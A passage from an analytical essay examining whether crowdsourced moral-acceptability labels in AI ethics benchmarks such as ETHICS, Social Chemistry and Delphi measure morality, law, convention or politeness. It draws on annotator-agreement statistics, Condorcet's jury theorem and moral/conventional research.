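The classmates' ratings of courtesy were reliable (0.82), but they correlated almost as strongly with the classmates' ratings of honesty (0.74) and only weakly with courtesy on the word test (0.13). The children may have rated classmates they liked as both polite and honest. The last correlation is low partly because the word test has low reliability, which lowers every correlation with it. Correcting for unreliability in both measures raises 0.13 to about 0.27, still far below 0.74.

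Social Chemistry measures several traits but in effect uses only one method, because workers answered the questions about badness, pressure and legality on the same kind of form. The line in the plot could therefore mean that bad acts tend to be illegal and discouraged, or that workers formed one overall impression of an act and answered every question to match. The first explanation is surely true to some extent, but the data can't show how much the second adds.

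A fuller test could measure wrongness and illegality both by ratings and by choices between pairs of acts, as in Scruples. It would still need to include acts that are wrong but legal, or illegal but not wrong. Otherwise even perfect measures of wrongness and illegality would correlate almost perfectly and wrongly appear to measure the same thing. Psychologists have since developed more elaborate statistical versions of the method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a paper for the method's 65th anniversary, reports that these versions often fail to converge on a solution and blur the distinction between trait and method.

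### How a critic that knows only the law can win

Suppose a test set labels 1,000 acts with their correct moral verdicts, and law and morality agree on 900 of the acts and conflict on 100. A norm critic that has learned only the law gets the 900 right and the 100 wrong, so it scores 90 per cent. A critic that has learned morality but makes random errors on 10 per cent of acts gets the same score.

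Now suppose the researchers drop acts that annotators disagree on, and this removes 80 of the 100 conflicting acts and none of the others.

| | Acts | Legal critic, correct | Moral critic, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| After filtering | 920 | 900 (97.8%) | about 828 (90%) |
| Conflicting acts that remain | 20 | 0 (0%) | about 18 (90%) |

The legal critic now looks much better than the moral one, although neither has changed. A developer who chose between them by overall accuracy would pick the critic that is wrong every time law and morality conflict. Reporting accuracy separately for the 20 remaining conflicts would reveal this, but someone would first have to identify those conflicts.

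Filters tend to remove conflicting acts when annotators use different standards. Suppose that 70 per cent of workers answer by morality and 30 per cent by law, and that five workers label each act. They all agree on the 900 ordinary acts. On a conflicting act, the chance that all five agree is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17 per cent, so requiring unanimity removes about 83 of the 100 conflicts. Requiring four of the five to agree removes about 44. The legal critic then gets 900 of the remaining 956 acts right, or 94.1 per cent, and still beats the moral critic.

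If every worker used the same standard, they would agree even on acts where standards conflict, so the filter would keep those acts and their labels would show which standard the workers used. Filtering therefore does the most damage when a label mixes several constructs.

### What ETHICS filtered out

In ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues kept a short commonsense scenario only if at least four of the five workers who relabelled it agreed. They kept a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes, with at least 95 per cent for the same verdict. They also avoided divisive topics, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly sexual or political posts.

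They applied this filter because they did not want models to classify ambiguous moral dilemmas. This is sensible for a benchmark because it makes errors easier to interpret. If a third of annotators reject a label, a model that also rejects it may just be matching a reasonable minority, whereas labeling "I kicked my dog" acceptable is a plain mistake.

The agreement filter also removes some of the best evidence about what the labels measure. Many people think mercy killing can be right, though it is illegal in most countries, and many think capital punishment is wrong, though it is lawful in some American states. Workers' verdicts on these two topics would help show whether they were following the law or their own moral views. The filter keeps some useful scenarios, such as lying to a friend, which is legal but condemned by nearly everybody. These scenarios help distinguish moral judgments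 from legal ones, but not from judgments about what other people disapprove of.

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which the votes split between 40 and 60 per cent. They tested whether models were less certain about these posts than about clear cases, using a measure on which guessing scores 50 per cent and perfect separation scores 100. The three language models tested in 2020 scored 56, 58 and 69 per cent, so a critic trained on uncontroversial cases may give a confident verdict on a controversial one. The posts don't show why people disagreed, so they can't serve as discriminating items without further work.

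Hendrycks and colleagues then asked ten English-speaking workers from India to label each short scenario in the test set, and took the majority answer, breaking ties at random. This answer matched the original label 93.9 per cent of the time. In an appendix, they suggest that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. In the main text, they interpret the same figure as a sign of some disagreement across cultures. Without the workers' reasons, both explanations remain possible.

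The figure is evidence against the view that many of the labels depend on customs peculiar to English-speaking Western countries. If they did, the Indian majority should have differed from them more often, because the filter removed scenarios that divided workers in the United States, Canada and Britain but would have kept any that those workers agreed on and Indians rejected. The figure is much weaker evidence that the labels measure morality, because theft and assault are illegal, rude and widely condemned in India too. Taking the majority of ten also hides any disagreement among the Indian workers.

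Newer benchmarks also report agreement after filtering. *ScopeBench* (2026) classifies norms as universal or specific to one culture, and three annotators check each classification. The vote is unanimous for 97.44 per cent of the 3,323 norms in the released data, but the builders disclose that they had already dropped norms without two-thirds agreement. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people agree on a norm's scope in general.

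### Different values or different readings of the question

If the terms of the model vary between annotators, disagreement could have several causes. Two people may give the standards different weights, which amounts to reading the question differently. They may read it the same way but hold different moral views, so *M* is +1 for one and −1 for the other. Or one of them may be stricter in general, or may have misread the sentence.

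*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises Social Chemistry, Moral Stories and several other benchmarks for treating majority votes as correct and disagreement as noise. The objection is partly mistaken for Social Chemistry, because only one worker answered for most of its rules, so those rules have no majority. But 400 of the rules have 50 answers each, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed those answers alongside answers from 11 language models.

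The answers come from 100 American workers, 83 of them white, so the group is not especially varied. The question was what portion of people probably agree with each rule, such as "It's bad to start relationships in the workplace". Galarnyk and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the disagreement observed between answers to the same rule, and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was −0.032 for the workers and between 0.109 and 0.155 for the language models, depending on the prompt.

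An alpha of about zero would mean that knowing the rule barely helps you predict a worker's answer. That is hard to believe when the rules range from "It is good to be patient" to "It's okay to have an abortion". The figure is also below −1/49 (about −0.02), the lowest alpha possible with 50 answers to every rule, so there may be missing answers or an error in the calculation. It would be unwise to conclude from it that Americans have no shared norms.

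Even a correct figure would not show that the workers had different values, because the question measures perceived approval. Two people who both disapprove of office romances could give different estimates because one pictured the whole country and the other pictured colleagues. Forbes and colleagues had already looked for demographic differences in responses to the same 400 rules and found only small ones. Women and city dwellers, for example, tended to give slightly higher estimates of agreement.

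Galarnyk and colleagues also compared each model's answer with the most common answer in each demographic group. All 11 models came closest to people who had never married and had no children, and nine came closest to those under 30. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 and the other three to those earning under $30,000, so the paper's conclusion that models align with wealthier people holds for only eight of the 11. These comparisons show whose guesses about public opinion the models' answers resembled in 2024. Comparing the answers with people's own values might have matched the models to different groups.

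Annotators' written reasons are better evidence of which construct is measured than their agreement is. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) had native Arabic speakers rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and justify every rating. Three people rated each of 9,738 replies. The researchers then read the justifications for the 50 replies with the widest disagreement, all of which had received both a 1 and a 5. For almost all of these replies, both sides gave coherent reasons but applied different criteria.

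A user asked how to get beer while under the legal drinking age. One annotator, judging by the law, gave the reply a 5 because it refused to help a minor obtain alcohol. Two others, judging by religion, gave it a 1 because it ignored the prohibition on alcohol and advised waiting until the legal age. The dataset averages the three ratings to 2.3, which doesn't reflect any annotator's judgment.

Other disputes had different causes. When a user asked whether God creates evil, annotators who knew the theology still held different beliefs about the doctrine. On a question about marrying two women, two annotators noticed that the reply implied a limit of two wives, although the Qur'an permits up to four. The third apparently missed this. Some annotators were also consistently stricter than others. The strictest had average ratings between 1.0 and 2.1, while the most lenient averaged 4.0 to 4.3.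 Altinisik and colleagues think calibrating the annotators could reduce differences in strictness, but that disputes over doctrine reflect legitimate pluralism.

These 50 cases show that people from broadly similar cultures can give opposite answers because they apply different standards, and that the ratings alone would not reveal this. We can't infer from these cases how often workers on ETHICS or Social Chemistry read a question differently, because they are the most extreme of nearly 10,000 and concern chatbot replies.

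People can also agree on a label but disagree about the standard behind it. *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements* (May, Flek and Welch, 2024) uses 898 statements containing numbers from the Commonsense Norm Bank. The researchers asked 30 annotators, mostly Americans, to replace one number in each statement with the range for which the given verdict would still hold. The ranges overlapped by only 39 per cent on average. In 16 per cent of responses, annotators gave no range. The researchers count these responses as rejecting the verdict, but their instructions told annotators to answer the same way when the number could not be changed.

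One statement says that buying alcohol for a 25-year-old brother is ethical. Two annotators accepted it, but one would allow it from age 18 and the other from 20. At 25, their labels match and are consistent with American law, which sets the drinking age at 21. If the brother were 20, both annotators would still approve, although he would be under the legal drinking age. If he were 19, the annotators would also disagree with each other. Changing only his age therefore makes the item distinguish between standards that give the same label at 25.

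## Do the labels track moral rightness?

Suppose every annotator has morality in mind, and not law or manners. Their labels then record what these people think is wrong, and they could all be mistaken. Anyone who treats a majority label as the moral truth needs an argument to connect the two, and it would go roughly like this:

1. Some acts really are wrong and others are not, so there is something for annotators to be right about.
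2. An annotator is right more often than a coin toss would be.
3. Annotators make their mistakes independently of one another.
4. So the majority verdict is probably correct, and becomes more reliable as more annotators vote.

The conclusion follows from the premises by a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out along with its later variants. If each of five annotators is right with probability *p*, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

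*P* = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.7 this gives 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 0.84, so the majority of five is right more often than a single annotator. For *p* = 0.4 it gives 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010, or about 0.32, so the majority is right less often than a single annotator. With 101 annotators, the majority is almost always right in the first case and right only about 2 per cent of the time in the second. Adding annotators therefore strengthens whatever tendency they already have, whether towards the right answer or away from it.

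### Is there anything to be right about?

A benchmark compares a model's answers with a set of correct ones. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethics therefore assumes moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers disagree about moral realism. Emotivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses a feeling about murder, so it can't be true or false. Error theorists think it is a factual claim, but a false one, because there are no moral facts. On either view, neither annotators nor anyone else can be right that an act is wrong.

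LaCroix and Luccioni go too far when they conclude that nobody can benchmark ethics if realism is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a jury theorem needs only a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Constructivists, who think that people in some sense make moral facts rather than discover them, can supply one if the society had settled the matter before the annotators voted. The argument therefore needs less than realism, but a researcher who calls a label "correct" still takes a side against emotivists and error theorists.

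According to the encyclopedia, a more serious problem for political votes is that voters in a presidential election may be answering different questions, such as who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, each with its own right answer. The same problem applies to acceptability labels. If annotators understand "unacceptable" as "rude", the theorem shows only how often the majority is right about rudeness.

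### Are annotators better than chance?

Nobody knows how often crowdworkers are right about morality, because there is no answer key to check their labels against. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difficulty with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The mean guess was very close to the true weight, but we know this only because somebody weighed the ox. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, since a moral question has no single answer that anyone can verify.

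Their main target is Delphi, the model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, use a similar comparison. They suggest that a moral realist could defend averaging people's judgments by pointing out that guesses at the number of marbles in a jar come closer to the truth when averaged. Jiang and colleagues don't commit themselves to this defence, and it fails if most people err in the same direction, as they do when reporting their heights on dating websites.

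An answer can exist even if nobody can verify it, so the charge of a category error is somewhat hasty. Talat and colleagues seem to rely on such answers themselves. They observe that prejudice against Roma people is common in Europe and that most people in some areas hold anti-Roma views, and they call this discrimination unethical. If they are right, those majorities are mistaken, so the moral question has a correct answer. The example works much better as an objection to the claim that annotators beat chance. If a researcher asked annotators from such an area whether a landlord may turn away Roma tenants, the annotators might well be right less than half the time.

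Talat and colleagues also point to past majorities that were wrong, citing the justification of slavery in the nineteenth century and homophobia in the twentieth. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief that is hard to escape in one age may look absurd in the next, and they see no reason why later generations should judge present opinion more kindly. But these cases are famous because the majority got them wrong. Many of the same people also condemned murder, theft and breaking promises, and most of us still agree with them. History therefore shows that ordinary people's accuracy varies a great deal by topic, not that they are worse than chance about acts in general. It also shows that people who share a prejudice find it hard to tell which topics they are wrong about.

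Annotators can also misjudge an item because they don't know enough about the situation. Suppose the item reads "I took the car keys from my neighbour's coat." Most people would call this wrong, and most would change their minds on learning that the neighbour was drunk and about to drive. Talat and colleagues object that short texts leave out this sort of context, and that nobody can list in advance which details will matter. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. The experiment suggests that a person's verdict on a sentence doesn't reliably predict their verdict on the event, though it doesn't show which answers were better.

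Taking somebody's keys is usually wrong, so the label is reasonable if it applies only to the sentence as written, and Hendrycks and colleagues meant their ETHICS labels for ordinary circumstances. But a norm critic that scores an agent's actions has to assess particular cases, including ones where the agent takes a drunk neighbour's keys.

### Do they make their mistakes independently?

Crowdworkers usually label alone and can't copy one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring from this that their errors are independent. Votes that don't influence each other can still go wrong together if something influences all of them, such as shared evidence, a shared language or a shared way of looking at things. All five annotators of the car-key item read the same incomplete sentence, so if one of them misjudges the neighbour's case, the others probably will too,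 and adding a hundred more readers of that sentence would not help.

Suppose annotators are right 80 per cent of the time on ordinary acts, which make up four-fifths of a dataset, and 30 per cent of the time on the remaining fifth, where most of them share a prejudice. Suppose also that they err independently within each group of acts. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, the same as in the first calculation.

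| Acts | Share of dataset | One annotator right | Majority of five right | Majority of a huge group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 80% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| Shared prejudice | 20% | 30% | 16% | nearly 0% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 79% | 80% |

Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority of five annotators would be right 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of a huge group would almost always be right. Here the majority of five is right 79 per cent of the time, and adding more annotators never raises that much above 80. On the acts where annotators share a prejudice, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right.

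Filtering by agreement helps only partly, because it removes scattered mistakes but keeps the errors that annotators make together. If a researcher keeps only the acts on which at least four of five annotators agree, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for the short scenarios in ETHICS, about 71 per cent of the acts in this example remain, and 84 per cent of their labels are right. About 95 per cent of the remaining wrong labels are on the acts affected by prejudice, up from 78 per cent before filtering.

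The example also shows why the argument is hard to rescue by adjusting its premises. Annotators beat chance across all acts, but their errors are not independent. Considering only the acts affected by prejudice makes their errors independent, but on those acts they don't beat chance. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension in jury theorems. As one takes more shared influences into account, independence becomes more plausible, but one is also more likely to find circumstances that mislead nearly everybody, and a large group does only about as well as its circumstances allow.

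More varied annotators would help with prejudices that only some groups hold. Having workers from India relabel ETHICS was a modest check of this kind, but it can't reveal mistakes that those workers share with the original ones.

### Lay judgments as evidence for a moral theory

Ordinary judgments can be evidence about morality without settling it. Philosophers constantly rely on them to test theories. For example, people can tell without studying moral philosophy that a theory that approved of torturing a child for fun would be a bad one. The moral philosopher John Rawls turned this practice into a method. As Jiang and colleagues recount, he proposed in 1951 that a philosopher should collect many people's judgments about many cases, look for patterns, and state those patterns as general principles that could be extended to new cases. Looking for what the judgments have in common would remove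 individual quirks.

It would not remove prejudices that people have in common. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that ethical theory has to "work from both ends". The theorist drafts principles that fit people's judgments and looks for clashes between the two. At each clash, the theorist revises whichever is harder to defend, until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

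Suppose most people in a town think that a landlord may turn away Roma tenants, but that a school or hospital may not turn away a child because of who her grandparents are. Their views on schools and hospitals might rest on the principle that nobody should be denied a basic good because of ancestry. That principle also rules out turning away Roma tenants. Unless the townspeople can find a reason to make an exception for housing, they should change their minds about the landlord. The majority view of the landlord would still count as evidence, but their other judgments would outweigh it.

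Rawls also limited which opinions he started from. He used considered judgments, which people make under conditions that favour judging well. The people making them know the relevant facts, are calm, stand to gain nothing from the answer, and feel sure of it.

Quick paid labels meet some of the conditions for considered judgments. Workers have no stake in a quarrel between strangers. The writers of the short ETHICS scenarios had to think of clear cases, and other workers checked them, which may be a rough substitute for feeling sure. But a one-sentence scenario often leaves out relevant facts, and workers paid by the task earn more if they spend less time thinking about each one. The social judgments in Social Chemistry 101 can't be the annotators' considered judgments, because workers were instructed to report the rule-writer's view instead of their own. The chatbot ratings that Altinisik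 and colleagues collected come closer, since each annotator had to justify every rating. A researcher could go further by showing workers the strongest argument against their verdict, asking again a week later, and keeping only the verdicts that don't change.

Jiang and colleagues support their approach by citing work in experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study people's intuitions and has found them surprisingly stable across demographic groups. If moral labels are also stable across groups, they are less likely to record only the habits of one group of workers. But this stability is evidence only of reliability, since people of every age and income could share a mistake.

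Talat and colleagues doubt that conflicting judgments can serve even as a starting point. Builders of moral datasets often advertise the diversity of their labels. This makes sense for describing a population, but Talat and colleagues argue that a set of norms built from contradictory judgments would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that this confuses a method's inputs with its results. Scientists also start from conflicting observations, and resolve the conflicts with better samples or better theories.

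Jiang and colleagues are right about the general principle, but it doesn't help Delphi much. In reflective equilibrium, people resolve a conflict between judgments by asking which one they have better reason to keep, whereas a model trained to predict labels gives the more common judgment a higher probability. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies as these philosophical methods require. In a later account of the project, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues also say that the model does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium, and present it as a foundation for work that might.

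### What relabelling part of ETHICS found

Nobody has a definitive list of correct moral answers, so the next best check is to have people who have studied ethics review the labels and note where they disagree. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin did this in 2024 with 100 prompts from each of three parts of ETHICS that are based on moral theories, including the deontology and utilitarian parts.

In the utilitarian part, each prompt is a pair of scenarios, and the label indicates which one is more pleasant. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19 per cent of the pairs. If they drew the sample at random, the rate for the whole part probably lies between about 12 and 28 per cent. For comparison, LaCroix and Luccioni cite an estimate that on average 3.3 per cent of labels in commonly used machine learning datasets are wrong, and up to 10 per cent in some.

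The comparison is not quite fair to the crowdworkers. Anyone who doubts a label on a photograph can look at the photograph, but workers on the utilitarian task had to judge how pleasant a scenario would be for a typical person from the United States. Two researchers aren't obviously better judges of that than a group of workers who live in the United States, Canada or Britain. The 19 per cent is a rate of disagreement, and the researchers may have made some of the errors. Still, a second careful reading often gives a different answer, which is a problem for labels that are treated as correct.

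The other faults don't depend on whose opinion is better. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin judged that 17 per cent of the utilitarian prompts and 8 per cent of the deontology prompts needed more context before anyone could answer them correctly, so the car-key problem is fairly common, at least in these parts of the benchmark. A further 18 per cent of the deontology prompts didn't test ethical reasoning, because a reader could answer them by knowing what is physically impossible. If someone's excuse for not feeding a neighbour's cat were "I was on the Moon that afternoon", a model could reject it without knowing anything about duties.

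Clausen and colleagues object to the same parts of ETHICS on different grounds. Utilitarianism and deontology are theories about what makes acts right, and applying them to a case takes some training. Anonymous crowdworkers did this for ETHICS, so the labels describe how lay people understand a theory. Clausen and colleagues add that the benchmark's examples look more like commonsense reasoning, personal preference and etiquette than moral judgments derived from principles.

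None of these error rates applies directly to acceptability labels, because Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin did not relabel the commonsense morality part, which contains the "clearly wrong" verdicts. Those labels might be more accurate, since workers wrote them for flagrant cases and didn't have to apply a theory or guess what an average American would find pleasant. But missing context probably affects them too, because the scenarios are often just as short. Relabelling a few hundred of these scenarios, preferably with a reason for each label, could settle the question.

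### The dispute over Delphi

Talat and colleagues also object to how the labels are used. They argue that a model like Delphi at best predicts what its annotators would have said, which could be useful for studying those people. But Delphi answers questions about acts with moral judgments, and making a moral judgment means telling people what to do. Talat and colleagues conclude that the model is normative, whatever its builders call it, and that it treats the average view as the correct one.

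Jiang and colleagues answer that one can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and published the most common answers by country, and nobody thinks its staff are telling people how to behave. Delphi's outputs can be read the same way. Concluding that a moral view is right because most people hold it would take a further argument. Jiang and colleagues say they do not offer one, and they warn against using Delphi for advice.

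This defence works well for the dataset but less well for the model. Jiang and colleagues explain the difference between description and prescription with two sentences, "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi's answers take the second form, without the country, date or percentage that a survey would report. Surveys of this kind also often draw a random sample from a defined population, while crowdsourcing usually involves no particular sampling strategy, as Clausen and colleagues note. Delphi would be much more like a survey if it answered that about nine in ten of its mostly white American annotators would call an act wrong.

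The builders didn't keep strictly to description either. They acknowledge evaluating the model by prescriptive standards, including majority votes and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they say excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. They also trained a second version on extra labels, many of them for questions about gender and race, to reduce its prejudices. These steps were sensible, but only if the most common answer can be wrong, since a purely descriptive model of a prejudiced population would be accurate when it reproduced the prejudice.

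The wording has since become more careful. The earlier paper says that Delphi predicts the "correct" judgment 92.8 per cent of the time. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues report the same figure as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' labels. They say that the model predicts the judgments of participants in the United States, and that they don't necessarily endorse those judgments. They still call the training data a textbook, although it is a record of opinions.

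One of Talat and colleagues' objections would apply even if every label were correct. They argue that moral views improve because people can challenge them, as opponents of slavery did. A crowdworker could at least be asked to defend a verdict, but a model trained on thousands of workers' labels produces new verdicts that none of them gave and nobody is accountable for. They compare this to "populism without democracy", since it appeals to majorities without letting anyone take part. This is a reason to be careful about where a norm critic makes decisions.

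### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni think it is impossible, and have three arguments besides the one about realism. They begin with the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The answers describe what people say they prefer, so LaCroix and Luccioni argue that scoring a car's software against them derives an "ought" from an "is". This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes that step without an argument, but the case for trusting majorities tries to provide one by adding the premise that people are usually right. That premise may be false, as it is for some topics, but adding it removes the logical error.

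They also argue that philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no right answer, so it is a mistake to mark a model's answers to them right or wrong. They include Scruples among their examples because Lourie and colleagues describe part of it as dilemmas, but that part consists of random pairs of everyday actions, many of them trivial, and has little in common with philosophers' dilemmas. The objection mostly doesn't apply to ETHICS, because its builders deliberately avoided dilemmas and, as a result, it tests only the easy part of ethics.

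The remaining argument would apply even if all the labels were true. No dataset can include every unusual situation, so a model that has learned the common cases may fail in a rare one, where somebody could get hurt. This is a strong reason not to certify a model as ethical based on a test score. It is weaker as a proof that benchmarks are impossible, because it would also rule out tests for medical software, which also can't cover every case but are still worth running.

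LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because people understand that values belong to somebody. Researchers would then claim only that a model aligns with a certain set of values in a certain context. Developers would still face the moral question of whose values an agent should follow, but they would have to say whose they had chosen. For ETHICS, such a claim might be that a model agrees with at least four in five English-speaking crowdworkers about acts that other crowdworkers thought clearly wrong or clearly not wrong. A test score can support that claim without any assumption about moral truth.

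## Convention, politeness and law

Annotators may call an act unacceptable because it breaks a custom, is rude or is illegal, even if they don't think it morally wrong. Psychologists have worked since the 1970s on distinguishing moral judgments from judgments about custom. They ask several questions about each act, whereas most acceptability labels rest on a single question.

### Turiel's interview

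Piaget and Kohlberg, two pioneers of research on moral development, thought that small children see all rules as things that adults impose and enforce. Elliot Turiel doubted this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. He asked children about a rule that somebody had broken, then asked them to imagine that the rule did not exist.

MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory* reproduces an interview of this kind with a four-year-old girl who had just seen a boy hit another child at her preschool. She said there was a rule against hitting hard. When the interviewer asked whether hitting hard would be all right without the rule, she said no, because the other child could get hurt and start to cry.

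Children answer differently about conventions. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, they think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if the teacher agrees or the school allows it, and they accept that schools may differ on this.

*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) sets out the questions that researchers in this tradition ask. The table applies them to a child who hits another child and a child who comes to school in pyjamas.

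| Criterion | Question | Typical answer about hitting | Typical answer about pyjamas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | How bad is it? | Very bad | Less bad |
| Generality | Would it be wrong at another school or in another country? | Yes | No |
| Independence from authority | Would it be wrong if the head teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |
| Justification | Why is it wrong? | Somebody gets hurt | There is a rule against it |

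The same questions apply to the blender. If a worker still objects to it after the residents' association drops its noise rule, the original "unacceptable" label was not based only on the rule.

Seriousness is the weakest of the criteria, because people can take a breach of convention very seriously. In a 2002 study cited in the Stanford entry, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched moral and conventional violations for seriousness and found that children no longer distinguished between them. This matters for acceptability labels because, of these criteria, a scale from "bad" to "very bad" measures only seriousness.

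A judgment can meet all the criteria for being moral and still be mistaken. Someone who thinks that interracial marriage is seriously wrong everywhere, whatever the law says, is making a moral judgment, but a mistaken one. The Stanford entry warns that researchers sometimes write as though showing that a judgment is moral also showed that it is true.

### Harmless acts that people condemn everywhere

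Turiel thought that people judge an act morally wrong when they see it as harmful, unjust or a violation of rights. In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues challenged this with interviews in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar. Hindus there condemned a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. The Hindus appeared to regard the son's behavior as a moral violation.

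Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about the facts. The Hindus believed that eating the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation, so they did see a victim. If this is right, two annotators with the same moral standard can give opposite labels because they disagree about what an act does.

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and the poorer Recife. Half the people in each city were of high social status (university students, among the adults) and half were of low status. The interviewers told them stories about offensive but harmless acts, along with some standard cases, and asked directly whether anyone was hurt. In one story, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week,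 and then doesn't because he is busy.

To determine whether someone took a moralising view of an act, interviewers asked whether anybody should stop or punish the person who did it, and whether it would be all right in a country where people often did it. The table gives the percentage of adults who wanted the person stopped or punished, and the percentage who thought the act wrong even where it was customary.

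| Story | Stop or punish, all adults | Wrong everywhere, all adults | Wrong everywhere, low-status Recife | Wrong everywhere, Philadelphia students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl pushes a boy off a swing | 89 | 72 | 83 | 67 |
| Boy ignores the school uniform rule | 60 | 17 | 40 | 7 |
| Man eats all his food with his hands | 34 | 21 | 37 | 3 |
| Woman cleans her bathroom with a cut-up national flag | 34 | 35 | 50 | 3 |
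| Son breaks his promise to his dying mother | 20 | 42 | 87 | 20 |
| Family eats its dog after a car kills it | 45 | 36 | 60 | 7 |
| Brother and sister kiss passionately in secret | 64 | 45 | 67 | 17 |
| Man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it | 64 | 64 | 87 | 23 |

The Philadelphia students mostly answered as Turiel would expect, but the low-status adults in Recife condemned most of the harmless acts wherever they happened. Different beliefs about harm don't seem to explain this, because adults named a victim other than the person acting in only 13 per cent of cases. When Haidt and colleagues excluded answers from anyone who saw harm in the story or wouldn't have been bothered by it, the low-status adults in Recife judged the act wrong everywhere 76 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the Philadelphia students. Social status made a large difference within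 each city, though the groups also differed in schooling, religion and, in some cities, race.

Turiel's supporters object to the question about punishment, since people punish breaches of convention too. The table supports this objection by showing that whether people would punish an act is separate from whether they think it universally wrong. Sixty per cent of adults would have stopped or punished the boy without a uniform, but only 17 per cent thought that ignoring such a rule was wrong everywhere. For the broken promise, 20 per cent favoured intervening and 42 per cent thought it wrong everywhere.

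The interviewers also never asked whether an authority could make the acts all right. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues asked this in 2016 and 2020. Their questions were closer to Turiel's, and they used similar stories, including one about defecating in a Buddhist temple. They found that people still treated many acts as moral violations while saying that the acts harmed nobody.

Edward Royzman and two colleagues suggested another explanation in 2014. To say whether wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong in a culture that had agreed to allow it, a person has to imagine that culture and ignore their own. People who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that it would still be wrong. Some of the apparent moralising may therefore come from people who find the question hard. The researchers also suggested that this explains the gap between social classes, but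 they collected no data comparing the classes. The scepticism about that step in the Stanford entry is justified.

### Harmful acts that people excuse

Kelly and colleagues tested the other half of Turiel's theory, that people judge harmful acts to be wrong everywhere, regardless of what the authorities say. They observed that nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies were the kind that happen on a school playground, even in a study of imprisoned murderers. So they asked 1,635 adults online about harsher acts. Each person read two versions of a story and answered "Is it OK?" for both.

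In one story, a ship's officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes. Many people accepted this when the story was set 300 years ago but not when it was set in 2004. In another, a teacher spanks a pupil who keeps hitting other children. Five per cent accepted this when the law and the head teacher forbade spanking, but 44 per cent did when both allowed it. The setting made much less difference to judgements of slavery, which 11 per cent accepted when the example was ancient Greece and Rome and 7 per cent when it was the American South.

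The philosopher Ben Fraser objected in 2012 that these people may have held one moral principle throughout, that harming someone is permissible when it is the only way to achieve something important enough. Three centuries ago, whipping may have been the only punishment harsh enough to keep a lookout sober and the crew alive. Quintelier and Fessler (2015) reply in *Confounds in moral/conventional studies* with an improved version of the story, which they and a colleague had tested. In this version, both ships sail in international waters in 2010, under the flag of a country that allows both whipping and withholding food as punishments. The crew of one ship always whip drunken sailors and think this appropriate, while the custom on the other ship is to withhold food. People were still more likely to accept the whipping where it was customary, so custom alone can affect whether people accept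 a harmful act.

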